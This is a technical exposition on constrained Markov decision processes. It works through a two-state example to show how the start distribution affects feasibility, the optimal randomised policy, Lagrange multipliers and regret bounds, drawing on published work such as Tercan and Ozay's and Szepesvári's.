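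The convexity argument relies on randomisation. At the fork, a deterministic policy puts the whole cost $\beta$ on one of the two budgets and so fails above $\beta=0.4$, half the limit for randomising policies. Feasibility is also much harder to check when the policy must be deterministic, as Szepesvári shows in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. In his construction, the states are the $N$ vertices of a directed graph, the actions are its edges, and leaving one chosen vertex costs 1. A deterministic policy that returns to this vertex every $k$ steps has a total cost of $1/(1-\gamma^k)$. An upper and a lower bound can force this total to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and a deterministic policy then satisfies both only if it passes through every vertex exactly once before returning. Deciding whether a graph has such a route, called a Hamiltonian cycle, is NP-complete, and no efficient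 general method is known. If the policy may randomise, feasibility can be checked with a linear program.

### When no policy can meet the budget

At $\beta=0.8$ the lowest possible cost in the two-state example is 0.4, so every policy exceeds the budget of 0.3 and more training would not help. The constraint can be met only by raising the budget to at least 0.4, reducing the share of episodes that start in L, or changing the environment so that $m(L)$ falls.

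In this case, the dual objective for $\lambda\ge 2$ is $0.8\cdot(-0.5\lambda)+0.2+0.3\lambda=0.2-0.1\lambda$, which falls without limit as the multiplier $\lambda$ grows. The coefficient 0.1 is the amount by which the lowest possible cost exceeds the budget. A training algorithm that raises $\lambda$ whenever the cost exceeds the budget would keep raising it forever. A growing multiplier suggests that the budget can't be met but doesn't prove it, since the multiplier also grows when a feasible policy exists but the algorithm fails to find it.

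A problem can also become infeasible while the start state stays the same. Brahmanage and Kumar fix an agent's starting point in a grid world and vary the probability that it moves in the intended direction. When this probability is too low, the linear program has no solution because the random movements raise the minimum cost above the budget.

### When another policy would pass

The policy of always moving has cost $\beta$, so it meets the budget exactly at $\beta=0.3$ and exceeds it at $\beta=0.5$. Any policy with $q$ up to 0.2 still meets the budget at $\beta=0.5$, so changing the policy solves the problem.

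Tercan and Ozay found this kind of failure in a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The pendulum is mounted at the surface of water, and the two constraints limit the time it spends submerged and the energy the motor uses. The optimal policy for episodes that mostly begin near the top exceeds the energy budget under most other start distributions. Balancing a pendulum that is already upright takes little torque, so this policy can use a lot of torque elsewhere without raising the average much. The optimal policies for starts near the bottom and for uniformly distributed starts use less torque and stay within the budget under a wider range of start distributions.

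When a policy exceeds its cost budget, published benchmark results sometimes show whether any policy could have met it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested five training algorithms on a simulated navigation task with hazards and a cost budget of 25 per episode. Four of them produced policies with mean costs between 47 and 55. The fifth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), had a mean cost of 19, which shows that, apart from sampling error, the budget was achievable under the task's start distribution. However, CPO collected only about a ninth of the reward of the best of the other algorithms.

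### When the average passes but one start cannot

At $\beta=0.5$ the two-state problem is feasible, and a policy with $q=0.2$ has an expected cost of exactly 0.3. Every policy has an expected cost of at least 0.5 from L, so the average is within budget only because half of the episodes start in R and have zero cost. A budget of 0.3 on the average therefore allows an expected cost of up to 0.6 from L.

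Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, call a state infeasible if its cost value exceeds the budget under every policy, or $m(s)>d$. Their example is emergency braking. A car that can decelerate by at most 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If an episode begins at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle, no controller can prevent the collision. A constraint on the average cost can still hold if enough episodes begin farther away or at lower speeds. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also contrasts one global constraint under the start distribution with a separate constraint for each possible start.

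Brahmanage and Kumar's method makes this allowance explicit by giving each start its own initial budget, which is $m(s)$ plus the difference between the overall budget and the lowest possible average cost. At $\beta=0.5$ this difference is 0.05, so an episode from L begins with a budget of 0.55 and one from R with 0.05. The weighted average of these budgets is 0.3, as required, but every episode from L has an expected cost above 0.3.

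### When episodes begin in states that had zero occupancy

The linear program leaves the policy's actions arbitrary in any state with zero occupancy. This can break a budget, as adding a third state K to the two-state example shows. In K the agent can wait, for no reward and no cost, or cross, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. Neither L nor R leads to K. If a fifth of the episodes start in L and the rest in R, always moving from L is optimal and costs 0.2.

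Two policies that always move from L but differ in K, where one waits and the other crosses, have the same occupancy measure under this start distribution, so the solver may return either. If instead a tenth of the episodes start in K, a fifth in L and the rest in R, the policy that waits still costs 0.2, but the one that crosses costs 0.4 and exceeds the budget. Test episodes under the old distribution could not have revealed this difference, however many were run. A policy can start in K without incurring any cost, since $m(K)=0$, but the optimisation had no reason to choose the safe action there under the old distribution.

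Giving K a small start probability during the optimisation can make matters worse when there is a budget, although any positive probability would be enough in an unconstrained MDP. Suppose 1% of episodes start in K, 20% in L and 79% in R. Moving and crossing together cost only 0.22, and crossing earns more than waiting, so the optimal policy now always crosses. Crossing was previously an arbitrary choice but is now the only optimal one, for the same reason that the pendulum policy uses so much torque away from the top.

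Robot policies show a similar weakness when tests begin in unfamiliar states. *RoboRecover* (2026) compares success rates from the standard initial state with those from mid-task states, which the robot reaches by replaying a sequence of earlier actions. Every policy did worse from the mid-task states, although the instruction and success criterion were the same. This is only indirect evidence about budgets, because the benchmark measures success, not cost, and some of these states may have been rare in training rather than absent.

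### What a measured average cost can establish

Evaluators often report cost as a single average over a set of test episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this average is an estimate, since measuring the expected cost exactly would take infinitely many episodes.

Ignoring sampling error, if a tested policy's average cost is within the budget, the problem is feasible under the test's start distribution. If the average is above the budget, this policy fails, but another might succeed. To check, the evaluator can train a second policy to minimise cost alone. If that policy also exceeds the budget, the budget may be impossible to meet, or training may have stopped short of the minimum cost.

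A finding that a cost budget can be met, or that a policy breaks it, holds for a particular start distribution. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) defines feasibility as a property of a policy and a start distribution together. A report that a policy meets the budget is therefore incomplete unless it states the start distribution.

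When costs cannot be negative, the average cost limits how often episodes can start in high-cost states. If the average is 0.3, at most 60% of episodes can start in states from which the policy's expected cost is 0.5 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.3. The average does not show which states those are, and Ma and colleagues raise this as one of their objections to constraints on the average.

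Breaking costs down by start state supplies the missing information. For $q=0.2$ at $\beta=0.5$, the cost is 0.6 from L and 0 from R. Reweighting these costs for $\beta=0.8$ gives a predicted average of 0.48. Comparing them with the minimum costs also shows how much is avoidable. Of the 0.6 from L, 0.5 is unavoidable under any policy, and the remaining 0.1 arises because this policy moves a fifth of the time.

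The spread of costs across episodes cannot replace a breakdown by start state. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10, for a mean of 10 against a budget of 25. One start state might account for all ten costly episodes and always lead to a cost of 100, or every start state might carry a 10% risk of that cost. If all episodes later began in the worst state, the mean would rise to 100 in the first case and stay at 10 in the second. Their measured results have the same ambiguity. CPO's mean cost of 19 was within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Each test episode used a newly sampled layout, so rerunning the costly layouts several times would help show whether the layout or chance was responsible.

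Counting violations does not resolve the ambiguity either, because neither their frequency nor their size shows where the costly episodes began. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods on a simulated four-legged robot. One exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes, by about 12 on average, and the other in 36%, by about 6, so the average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both.

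Random sampling can miss rare start states. If 1% of episodes begin in a certain state, a test of 100 randomly drawn episodes has a 37% chance of including none of them. A better method is to run a fixed number of episodes from each start state, or each group of similar ones, and then weight the results by how often those starts occur.

Reweighting is valid only if the start distribution is the only thing that has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list four other things that can shift: the agent's observations, how its actions are carried out, the transitions and the rewards. Recording the start states helps to distinguish a change in the starts from these other shifts. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) reports that a robot policy for handling a shirt succeeded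 in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, the researchers repeated the test from the same recorded initial conditions, and the policy failed in all 8 trials. Because the starts matched, the researchers could look for the cause elsewhere.

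## Why the best policy changes with the start distribution

The two-state example is small enough to solve for every start distribution. Moving from L earns more than staying, so the best policy moves as often as the budget of 0.3 allows. The expected cost is $\beta(0.5+0.5q)$, and keeping it at or below 0.3 requires

$$q\le\frac{0.6}{\beta}-1 .$$

Up to $\beta=0.3$ this limit is at least 1, so always moving is best. From there the best $q$ falls as $\beta$ rises. It reaches 0 at $\beta=0.6$, and beyond that point the problem is infeasible. Putting the best $q$ into the expected reward $\beta q+1-\beta$ gives

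$$V^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for } \beta\le 0.3,\\ 1.6-2\beta & \text{for } 0.3\le\beta\le 0.6.\end{cases}$$

| $\beta$ | Best $q$ | Reward | Cost | Multiplier $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | anything from 0 to 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 or more |

Every row has exactly one best $q$. The policy with $q=0.5$ is best at $\beta=0.4$, but at $\beta=0.2$ it earns 0.9 while the best policy earns 1, and at $\beta=0.5$ its cost of 0.375 exceeds the budget. No stationary policy is optimal for every $\beta$, so this problem has no uniformly optimal policy.

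### How low-cost starts leave room for others

Episodes that start in R incur no cost, so episodes that start in L can use the whole budget. If a fraction $\beta$ of episodes start in L, their average cost can be as high as $0.3/\beta$, which is 0.75 at $\beta=0.4$ and 0.6 at $\beta=0.5$. Staying incurs a cost of 0.5, and always moving would add another 0.5. The agent can therefore move half the time at $\beta=0.4$ and a fifth of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

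Giving the agent memory does not help, because the right $q$ depends on how often episodes begin in L, and the agent can remember only where its own episode began.

Other constraints that tie states together also make the best policy depend on the start distribution. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) studies a model with no cost budget, in which an attacker's coarse map merges several states into one "superstate", so the attacker must act the same way in all of them. The best compromise action depends on how often the attacker visits each merged state, which depends on where it starts.

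A uniformly optimal policy can still exist under a budget. If the discount factor in the two-state example is 0.5 or more, staying in L forever costs at least as much as moving once. The policy that always moves then has the highest reward and the lowest cost, so it is optimal for every $\beta$ at which the problem is feasible. The best policy depends on $\beta$ only if meeting the budget requires giving up reward.

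### A penalty tuned for one start distribution

The multiplier $\lambda$ in the table is the reward gained per unit of extra budget. Below $\beta=0.3$, part of the budget is unused, so extra budget adds no reward and $\lambda=0$. Above $\beta=0.3$, replacing a stay with a move adds 1 to the reward and 0.5 to the cost, so $\lambda=2$. At exactly $\beta=0.3$, the rate is 0 for budget increases and 2 for decreases, so cutting the budget by 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.02.

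This jump matters to anyone who replaces the constraint with a penalty and trains an ordinary MDP on the reward $r-\lambda c$. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this approach as common in constrained reinforcement learning. If engineers choose $\lambda=0$ because it is correct at $\beta=0.2$, the trained policy always moves, and its cost rises to 0.4 when $\beta$ rises to 0.4. If they choose $\lambda=2$, which is correct at $\beta=0.4$, and train at $\beta=0.2$, moving and staying have the same penalised value in L. The solver may then return "always stay", which earns 0.8 when 1 is possible.

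The best policy for the penalised problem always moves when $\lambda$ is below 2 and always stays when $\lambda$ is above 2. This holds at every $\beta$ because the penalised problem has no budget. The correct answer at $\beta=0.4$ is $q=0.5$, and no $\lambda$, however finely tuned, makes that the unique best policy.

### Why the best policy has to randomise

At $\beta=0.4$ the only feasible deterministic policy is to always stay, which earns 0.6, while moving half the time earns 0.8. The loss from using only deterministic policies is largest just above $\beta=0.3$. At $\beta=0.31$ the best feasible policy moves about 94% of the time and earns 0.98, but the only feasible deterministic policy still always stays and earns 0.69. Always moving would earn 1, so using only deterministic policies gives up almost the whole difference between always moving and always staying. Szepesvári makes this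 point in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

The need to randomise also means that the correct multiplier is not enough to find the policy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and standard solvers usually return one. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right $\lambda$ reduces a CMDP to an MDP the "scalarization fallacy". He compares it to thinking that any strategy will do in rock-paper-scissors because every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability. If the player always chooses rock, the opponent can switch to paper. Similarly, $q$ has to be chosen so that $\lambda=2$ would still be the right multiplier if it were optimised again. For $\beta$ between 0.3 and 0.6, the only such $q$ is the one that uses exactly the whole budget.

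Many algorithms adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost is below the budget. Suppose such an algorithm always switches to the best policy for the current $\lambda$. At $\beta=0.5$, when $\lambda$ is just below 2, the policy always moves and exceeds the budget by 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ is above 2, the policy always stays and leaves 0.05 of the budget unused, so $\lambda$ falls a quarter as fast as it rose. The algorithm therefore uses "always move" about a fifth of the time and "always stay" the rest. Averaged over training, this matches the correct $q=0.2$, but the policy at any single moment is one of the two extremes. When training stops, the final policy therefore either exceeds the budget or leaves part of it unused.

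Ding and colleagues object to convergence guarantees for this reason: a guarantee about the average over training can hide oscillations in the policies themselves. Their first remedy adds a small bonus for randomness, with weight $\tau$, and a small quadratic term in $\lambda$. With the bonus alone, the best policy in L for a given $\lambda$ is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.5\lambda-1)/\tau}},$$

which falls smoothly as $\lambda$ rises instead of dropping from 1 to 0 at $\lambda=2$. For $\tau=0.1$, a multiplier of 2 gives $q=0.5$, and a multiplier of about 2.28 gives $q=0.2$. Each multiplier now selects one policy, though the right multiplier still depends on $\beta$. In general the bonus also shifts the solution slightly, so $\tau$ has to be small. Ding and colleagues prove that the policies themselves converge under this method, and they prove faster convergence for a second method that does without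 the bonus.

Szepesvári instead proposes letting $\lambda$ adapt much faster than the policy. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this made the policy converge to the optimum, though slowly and with some oscillation. With the speeds reversed, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. According to the post, nearly all CMDP learning papers that use two speeds have the policy adapt faster.

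### The gain from sharing a budget

The best achievable reward $V^*(\beta)$ is a concave function of $\beta$ wherever the problem is feasible. In other words, a mixture of two start distributions does at least as well as the average of the two. Tercan and Ozay take this from a standard theorem on linear programs, but a direct proof is short. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be optimal occupancy measures for the feasible start distributions $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. As in the earlier proof that the feasible start distributions form a convex set, the mixture $\theta x_0+(1-\theta)x_1$ satisfies all the constraints for $\theta\beta_0+(1-\theta)\beta_1$. Its reward is $\theta V^*(\beta_0)+(1-\theta)V^*(\beta_1)$. The best reward for the mixed start distribution can only be equal or higher, so

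$$V^*\big(\theta\beta_0+(1-\theta)\beta_1\big)\;\ge\;\theta V^*(\beta_0)+(1-\theta)V^*(\beta_1).$$

The difference between the two sides is the gain from sharing one budget. Suppose a service runs equally many episodes in the morning, when $\beta=0.2$, and in the evening, when $\beta=0.4$. If each shift must keep its own average cost within 0.3, the rewards are 1 and 0.8, for an average of 0.9, and 0.1 of the morning budget is unused. If only the average for the whole day must stay within 0.3, that 0.1 can be used in the evening, so the agent can always move in both shifts and earn 1. With $\beta=0.4$ in the morning and 0.5 in the evening, sharing would bring no gain, because a unit of budget is worth 2 units of reward in both shifts, and moving budget between them would raise one reward as much as it lowered the other.

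Applied to single start states, concavity gives a bound that Tercan and Ozay also state. If every single start is feasible, then

$$V^*(\beta)\;\ge\;\sum_s\beta(s)\,V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best reward when all episodes begin in $s$ and the same budget applies. With $d=0.3$ the bound does not apply to the two-state example, because starting in L alone is infeasible. With $d=0.5$, the budget in Szepesvári's original version, the best rewards are 0 from L and 1 from R. At $\beta=0.5$ their average is 0.5, but always moving costs exactly 0.5 and earns 1, twice as much.

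Szepesvári distinguishes two definitions of uniform optimality, which differ in the same version. A policy can be optimal from every single start state or optimal for every start distribution, and without a budget the two are equivalent. With $d=0.5$, always staying is optimal from L, where it is the only feasible policy, and from R, where the choice of $q$ makes no difference. Yet at $\beta=0.5$ it earns only half of what is possible. Tercan and Ozay mention that a policy that depends on the start state can be robust to every start distribution, but this requires solving a separate problem for each start. Such a policy must keep every start within the budget, so here it would also stay in L and forgo the gain from sharing.

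The concavity of $V^*(\beta)$ gives a more general reason why no uniformly optimal policy can exist. The expected reward of any fixed policy, with or without memory, is linear in $\beta$. In the example, $V^*(\beta)$ bends at 0.3, so no single policy can achieve it for every $\beta$. Without a budget, $V^*$ is linear because it is the weighted average of the optimal values from each state.

In larger problems, the graph of $V^*(\beta)$ can have many bends. The dual program expresses this function as the lowest of finitely many linear functions of $\beta$, so its graph is made of linear pieces. On each piece, a single dual solution, and therefore a single multiplier, stays optimal. The policy may still have to change within a piece. In the example, the best $q$ falls from 1 to 0 as $\beta$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while $\lambda$ stays at 2.

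### Published versions of the result

The lack of uniformly optimal policies in CMDPs is an old result. Dolgov and Durfee attribute it to Kallenberg's 1983 book, and Szepesvári cites Altman's 1999 book for both this result and the need to randomise.

An example with $\gamma=0$ may look like a special case, since it ignores everything after the first step. An appendix to Ding and colleagues' paper therefore also works through Szepesvári's example with $\gamma=1/4$. In terms of costs, the budget there is 2/3, which is exactly the cost of staying in L forever. Always moving is best up to $\beta=2/3$, and after that the unique best policy moves with probability

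$$q=\frac{3-3\beta}{3\beta-1}.$$

At $\beta=7/9$ this is 1/2, and at $\beta=0.9$ it is about 0.18. Some convergence proofs for two-player Markov games treat each state as a separate small game, which relies on uniformly optimal policies. Because of this result, Ding and colleagues could not reuse that approach for CMDPs and had to develop a different one.

Dolgov and Durfee prove a similar result for the delivery company that has to buy its equipment in advance. There is a unique optimal plan for a vehicle that starts in good condition and another for one that starts broken, and each plan is suboptimal for the other start. The company must pay full price for the forklift if its policy delivers appliances with positive probability in any state. Taking an action less often therefore saves no money on equipment, and they prove that deterministic stationary policies are sufficient.

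They also prove that the decision version of this problem is NP-complete: given an MDP whose actions require reusable resources, limits on the total cost of those resources, and a number $Y$, is there a policy within the limits whose expected reward is at least $Y$? The hard part is choosing which resources to buy, because each must be bought whole or not at all, and $n$ resources can form $2^n$ bundles.

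The theorem does not apply to budgets on expected cost. Under such a budget, an action taken half as often contributes half as much to the expected cost. Dolgov and Durfee compare this to the easy problem of packing a knapsack with items that can be cut to size. A linear program solves the problem in polynomial time. CMDPs with expected costs become hard if the policy must be deterministic. They also become hard if the constraints use different discount factors, a result Szepesvári cites from a paper by Eugene Feinberg (2000). So the start distribution can change the best policy whether or not the problem is hard to solve.

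According to Dolgov and Durfee, there is no uniformly optimal policy because the state does not record which resources the company has. Adding this information to the state would turn the problem into an ordinary MDP with a uniformly optimal policy, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the number of resources.

### Training from a different set of start states

In reinforcement learning, designers often change the start distribution on purpose. An agent that always begins at the usual start may take a long time to find a state that matters, but a simulator can place it there directly. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reviews several such methods. One of them, by Salimans and Chen (2018), starts episodes at states from a single demonstration, and the exploration needed grows quadratically instead of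 exponentially.

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the benefit for methods that improve a policy by small steps in the direction of higher reward. Training uses a start distribution $\mu$, but the goal is a good policy from one particular start $s_0$. The number of steps in their bounds depends on the mismatch coefficient

$$D=\max_s\frac{\text{share of time the optimal policy spends in } s \text{, starting from } s_0}{\mu(s)} .$$

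If the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in a state whose probability under $\mu$ is 0.1%, then $D$ is at least 100. For the simplest method, the bound grows with $D^2$, so it is at least 10,000 times as large as for $D=1$. Agarwal and colleagues prove that methods of this kind must depend on $D$ to some extent, even if they compute the direction of improvement exactly. Natural policy gradient, a more elaborate method, avoids this dependence when its gradients are exact, so a broader start distribution matters less for it.

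*Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) applies the same idea by starting more episodes in rare but important states that expert demonstrations pass through. The aim is still good performance under the original start distribution.

Because there is no budget here, it is sound to train a policy under one start distribution, $\mu$, and use it under another. If $\mu$ gives every state positive probability, any policy that is optimal for $\mu$ is uniformly optimal, meaning optimal from every state, so it is also optimal for the original start distribution. This assumes that the policy can choose its actions separately in each state. A small neural network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and the best compromise can then depend on $\mu$ even without a budget.

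With a budget on the average cost, changing the start distribution changes the problem that training solves. Suppose a fifth of the episodes will start in L when the agent is in use, but training starts equally often in L and R. With $d=0.3$, training finds $q=0.2$. In use, this policy costs 0.12 and earns 0.84, although always moving would earn 1 and stay within the budget. If the two distributions are swapped, training finds $q=1$, and the cost in use is 0.5. Broader starts can thus make a policy too cautious if they occur in training, or too costly if they occur in use. The cost measured in training would be within the budget in both cases.

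Imperfect-information games have a related problem. A player who cannot see an opponent's cards has to infer them from how the game reached its present state, and artificial starts change how likely each hand is. *Data-Augmented Game Starts* warns that this can bias the strategies players learn, and proposes multi-task learning as a remedy.

In a CMDP, designers who know the start distribution in deployment can keep the broader starts and correct for them. They weight each episode by the probability of its start state in deployment divided by that state's probability in training. In the first case above, episodes from L get a weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and episodes from R a weight of $0.8/0.5=1.6$. The estimated cost of always moving is then $0.5\cdot 0.4\cdot 1=0.2$, which is correct. The rewards need the same weights, or training would divide the budget among the start states according to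 the wrong frequencies. Very unequal weights make the estimates noisy. Episodes from states where no real episode begins get a weight of zero, so they count towards neither the reward nor the budget, though they can still help the agent learn the effects of its actions.

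## Measuring how well a policy carries over to other start distributions

Weighting episodes during training works only if the designers know the start distribution in advance. If it changes later, they can solve the CMDP again or estimate how much the old policy loses. Tercan and Ozay solve the CMDP once, under a nominal start distribution $\beta_0$, and use that solution to bound the loss under any other.

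### Two-part regret

The usual measure of loss is regret, the best achievable reward minus the policy's own reward. Regret is misleading when a policy can exceed a budget. In the two-state example at $\beta=0.4$, always moving exceeds the budget and earns 1, while the best policy within the budget earns 0.8. Always moving would have a regret of −0.2, which is better than the regret of 0 for the best policy within the budget.

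Tercan and Ozay therefore use two numbers, $\delta$ for the violation and $\epsilon$ for the lost reward. Write $V^*(\beta,d)$ for the best reward under start distribution $\beta$ and budget $d$. In terms of costs, a policy $\pi$ has $(\delta,\epsilon)$-regret if

$$V_c^\pi(\beta)-d\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^*(\beta,\,d+\delta)-V_r^\pi(\beta)\le\epsilon .$$

The second condition compares the policy with the best policy allowed the same violation. At $\beta=0.4$, always moving exceeds the budget by 0.1. No policy with a budget of 0.4 earns more than 1, so the regret of always moving is $(0.1, 0)$.

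A wasteful policy has both kinds of regret. In the example with the third state K, crossing earns 1 and costs 2, while waiting earns and costs nothing. Suppose 40% of episodes start in L, 10% in K and 50% in R. A policy that stays in L and crosses in K costs 0.4 and earns 0.6. With a budget of 0.4, the best policy moves in L and waits in K, which earns 0.9. The wasteful policy's regret is $(0.1, 0.3)$.

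This measure works even where the CMDP is infeasible, because the policy always satisfies the enlarged budget. At $\beta=0.8$, the policy with $q=0.2$ has a cost of 0.48 and a regret of $(0.18, 0)$.

The definition can understate how much reward a policy loses when it leaves budget unused. The smallest pair that satisfies both conditions turns them into equalities, so $\delta$ can be negative. At $\beta=0.2$, the policy with $q=0.2$ costs 0.12, which gives $\delta=-0.18$. It has $\epsilon=0$ because it is compared only with policies that cost 0.12 or less, although always moving would earn 0.16 more and stay within the original budget. Tercan and Ozay mostly avoid this by setting $\delta=0$. The policy must then meet the original budget, and $\epsilon$ is how much less reward it earns than the best policy that meets that budget. From here on, "regret" means this $\epsilon$.

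### A bound from the dual solution

A policy's own reward is easy to recompute for a new $\beta$. The optimal value $V^*(\beta)$, which the regret also depends on, is harder to compute because it requires solving the CMDP again. Using an upper bound on $V^*(\beta)$ instead gives a safe estimate that never understates the regret.

The dual solution at $\beta_0$, the pair $(\lambda_0,W_0)$, supplies one, because it still satisfies the dual constraints at every other $\beta$:

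$$V^*(\beta)\;\le\;\sum_s\beta(s)\,W_0(s)+\lambda_0 d .$$

For the two-state example with $\beta_0=0.5$, the dual solution is $\lambda_0=2$, $W_0(L)=-1$ and $W_0(R)=1$. The bound is then $-\beta+(1-\beta)+0.6=1.6-2\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Bound from $\beta_0=0.5$ | Best reward within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0 | no feasible policy |

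In the last row, no policy meets the budget at $\beta=0.8$, but the bound is 0, which looks like an ordinary reward. The bound therefore does not replace the separate feasibility test.

The bound is a plane that touches the graph of $V^*$ at $\beta_0$ and lies above it elsewhere, because $V^*$ is concave. Lecture slides from Chalmers University of Technology state that the dual solution of a linear program is the rate at which the optimal value changes with the right-hand sides of the constraints. The start probabilities are right-hand sides, so $W_0$ gives the slope of the plane.

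In the example, the bound is exact for $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.6, where the same multiplier stays optimal. Solving at $\beta_0=0.2$, where $\lambda_0=0$, gives a second bound of 1. The lower of the two bounds equals $V^*(\beta)$ at every feasible $\beta$, so two solves recover the whole curve, though a large problem may need many more.

The same solution also gives a bound for policies that exceed the budget. Enlarging the budget by $\delta$ adds $\lambda_0\delta$ to the bound. For $q=0.2$ at $\beta=0.8$, with $\delta=0.18$, the bound rises from 0 to 0.36, which equals the policy's reward. With $\beta$ held at $\beta_0$, the formula bounds how much reward a larger budget could add.

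### Bounds from perturbation and concavity

Tercan and Ozay's second bound treats the change in $\beta$ as a disturbance of the linear program and limits how far the optimal solution can move. It has the form

$$|V^*(\beta)-V^*(\beta_0)|\;\le\;K\,\|\beta-\beta_0\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length and $K$ is the smaller of $\|r\|\,\|R^{-1}\|$ and $\|(\beta,d)\|\,\|R^{-1}\|+\|W_0\|$. The matrix $R$ contains the coefficients of the linear program, arranged according to which entries of the optimal solution are positive. A large $\|R^{-1}\|$ means that small changes in the data can move the solution a long way.

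In the two-state example with $\beta_0=0.5$, $\|R^{-1}\|$ is about 4.6. At $\beta=0.4$ this gives $K\approx 5.0$, and the distance between the start distributions is about 0.14. The bound therefore places $V^*(0.4)$ between −0.11 and 1.31. Every policy earns between 0.6 and 1 at $\beta=0.4$, so the bound does not narrow the range of possible values.

The first two of the three bounds have a fixed order, although Tercan and Ozay consider the three hard to compare analytically. Moving from $\beta_0$ to $\beta$ changes the dual bound by at most $\|W_0\|\,\|\beta-\beta_0\|$. Both candidates for $K$ are at least $\|W_0\|$, the first because $W_0$ solves a linear system with coefficients from $R$ and rewards on the right, and the second because it contains $\|W_0\|$ as a term. The perturbation method's upper bound is therefore never lower than the dual bound. Its advantage is that it also gives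 a lower bound.

That lower bound is guaranteed only near $\beta_0$. It relies on a theorem from *Conditioning of semidefinite programs* (Nayakkankuppam and Overton, 1999), which studies a class of optimisation problems that includes linear programs. For linear programs, the theorem assumes a unique, nondegenerate solution and a change small enough that the same entries stay positive, but Tercan and Ozay state the result for changes of any size. In the two-state example, the formula still gives a finite lower bound at $\beta=0.8$, where no policy is feasible. The upper bound holds even for large changes because the dual bound lies below it.

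The third bound uses concavity alone. Let $n$ be the number of states, $u$ the uniform start distribution and $\alpha$ the largest probability in $\beta$. The uniform distribution is a mixture of $\beta$, with weight $1/(n\alpha)$, and single start states that fill in what $\beta$ lacks. By concavity, $V^*(u)$ is at least the weighted average of the best rewards for these parts. Rearranging this for the part that belongs to $\beta$ gives

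$$V^*(\beta)\;\le\;\alpha n\,V^*(u)-\sum_s\big(\alpha-\beta(s)\big)V^*(s).$$

The formula requires $V^*(s)$ for every start state, so it fails if the problem is infeasible from any of them. It therefore can't be applied to the two-state example with $d=0.3$. With $d=0.5$, the best rewards are 1 from the uniform distribution, 0 from L and 1 from R. At $\beta=0.8$ the bound is $1.6-0.6=1$, but the best policy earns only 0.4. The earlier lower bound, the weighted average of the single-start rewards, is 0.2.

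| Bound | CMDPs to solve | Also a lower bound? | Linear in $\beta$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 1 | no | yes |
| Perturbation | 1 | yes, near $\beta_0$ | no |
| Concavity | number of states + 1 | yes | no |

Replacing $V^*$ with a linear upper bound turns the regret condition into a single linear inequality in $\beta$, which helps when the aim is to find all start distributions under which a policy does well. A lower bound can instead rule out start distributions, because the policy's regret must be too high wherever the bound exceeds its reward by more than $\epsilon$.

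### Which start distributions a policy can handle

Take the policy with $q=0.2$, which is optimal at $\beta_0=0.5$, and ask where it meets the budget and has a regret of at most 0.12. Its cost is $0.6\beta$, so it meets the budget up to $\beta=0.5$. Its reward is $1-0.8\beta$, which gives a regret of

$$V^*(\beta)-V_r^\pi(\beta)=\begin{cases}0.8\beta & \text{for }\beta\le 0.3,\\ 0.6-1.2\beta & \text{for }0.3\le\beta\le 0.5.\end{cases}$$

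The regret rises from 0 to 0.24 at $\beta=0.3$, then falls back to 0 at $\beta=0.5$. It is at most 0.12 when $\beta \le 0.15$ or $0.4 \le \beta \le 0.5$.

When few episodes start in L, moving too seldom there lowers the average return only slightly. Near $\beta=0.5$, the budget doesn't allow the policy to move more often. At intermediate values of $\beta$, enough episodes start in L for the loss to matter, and the budget allows a better policy.

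Such gaps are possible because the regret of a fixed policy is a concave function of the start distribution: it is the best reward, which is concave, minus the policy's reward, which is linear. The start distributions where regret is above a given threshold therefore form a convex set, and the remaining ones, where regret is low, can be in several separate pieces.

The dual bound from $\beta_0=0.5$ puts the regret at $0.6-1.2\beta$ throughout, so it finds only the piece from 0.4 to 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$ it puts the regret at 0.48, when the true figure is 0.08. The error has a simple source. The policy found at $\beta_0$ uses only actions that are optimal for the penalised reward $r-\lambda_0c$, so $W_0(s)=V_r^\pi(s)-\lambda_0V_c^\pi(s)$ in every state it visits. If episodes under the new $\beta$ begin only in such states, substituting this into the bound gives

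$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\lambda_0\big(d-V_c^\pi(\beta)\big).$$

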